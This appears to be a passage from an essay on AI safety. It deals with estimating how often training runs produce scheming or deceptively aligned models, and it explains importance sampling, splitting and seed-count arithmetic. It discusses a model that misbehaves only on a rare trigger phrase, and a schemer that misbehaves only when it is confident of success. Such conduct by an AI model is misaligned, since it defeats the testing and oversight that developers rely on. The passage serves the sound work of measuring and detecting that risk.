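Belrose and Pope conclude that the probability of scheming arising on its own is perhaps 0.1% or less. Wheaton's *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default* also gives deceptive alignment a very low probability, assuming that developers keep training models to follow directions within ethical limits. Neither figure is necessarily a share of runs, since a 0.1% probability could mean that one run in a thousand produces a schemer or that there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that nearly every run does.

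The difference matters when the world trains many models. On the first reading, each run has an independent 0.1% chance of producing a schemer, so 1,000 runs have a 63% chance of producing at least one. On the second, there is a 0.1% chance that almost every run produces a schemer, and otherwise none does. If a few dozen runs with new seeds passed a test that reliably detects scheming, that would nearly rule out the possibility that almost every run schemes, but it would hardly change an estimate that one run in a thousand does.

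Such rare cases barely change an average. Suppose every run of one setup scores 95 out of 100 on some measure of alignment. In another setup, one run in a thousand scores 0 and the rest score 95.1. Both setups average about 95. A developer who trained 100 models with the second setup would have about a 90% chance of never seeing a run that scores 0.

Even together, the average and standard deviation don't determine how often extreme results occur. A result at least five standard deviations below the average occurs about once in 3.5 million runs if the distribution is normal, but it can occur as often as once in 26 runs under other distributions with the same average and standard deviation. Average alignment scores over a few seeds therefore can't rule out a run like the one outlier among the 512 maze agents.

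Statisticians can estimate some probabilities that are too small to measure by ordinary sampling. In *importance sampling*, they draw cases from a different distribution q, in which the rare event E is more common, and correct for the change:

P(E) = E_q[ 1_E(x) p(x)/q(x) ]

Here p is the real distribution, and 1_E(x) is 1 if the event happens in case x and 0 otherwise. Suppose a model misbehaves only when a prompt contains a certain three-word phrase, which appears in one prompt in a billion. Finding the phrase is difficult, but a tester who has found it can add it to every prompt. If the model then misbehaves half the time, the tester can estimate the real rate as one in two billion without running billions of prompts.

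The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on the theory of alignment, has tested methods of this kind on small language models. Its researchers estimated how often random inputs from a known distribution make a model produce a particular rare output. These estimates concern rare inputs to one trained model. Every training run could produce a model that misbehaves on one input in a billion, so a failure can be rare for users and still affect all runs. A careful schemer would misbehave rarely in this way, because it would do so only when it was confident of success.

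The same mathematics applies to rare runs, with the seed in place of the input. In the idealized XOR network with 50 hidden units, training fails about once in 440,000 runs. A forecaster who knows why it fails can choose starting weights that leave one of the four roles empty and confirm that training then fails. The chance that a particular role starts empty is (3/4)⁵⁰, and multiplying this by four, for the four roles, gives approximately the overall failure rate. For a language model, nobody knows which starting weights or data orders make misalignment more likely, and every sample requires a training run. If good and bad starting points are as finely mixed as in the riddled-basin experiments, there may be no useful region to sample from.

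Another method, called *splitting*, uses warning signs that appear partway through training. Suppose a run must pass through three stages to become misaligned, with a 10% chance of reaching each stage from the one before. Researchers could start 100 runs, copy the ten or so that reach the first stage until they have 100 again, give the copies new random draws, and repeat. They could then estimate a probability of one in a thousand from about 300 partial runs, while ordinary sampling would need thousands of full runs for similar precision. The method works only if the warning sign comes before misalignment and the copies can still turn out differently after it appears.

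Without such methods, the claim that misaligned runs are rare takes many more seeds to confirm than to refute. If one run in a thousand were misaligned, 300 runs would include three or more misaligned ones less than 1% of the time, so finding three would be strong evidence of a higher rate. Showing that the rate is below one in a thousand would take about 3,000 runs without a single failure, which is feasible only for small models.
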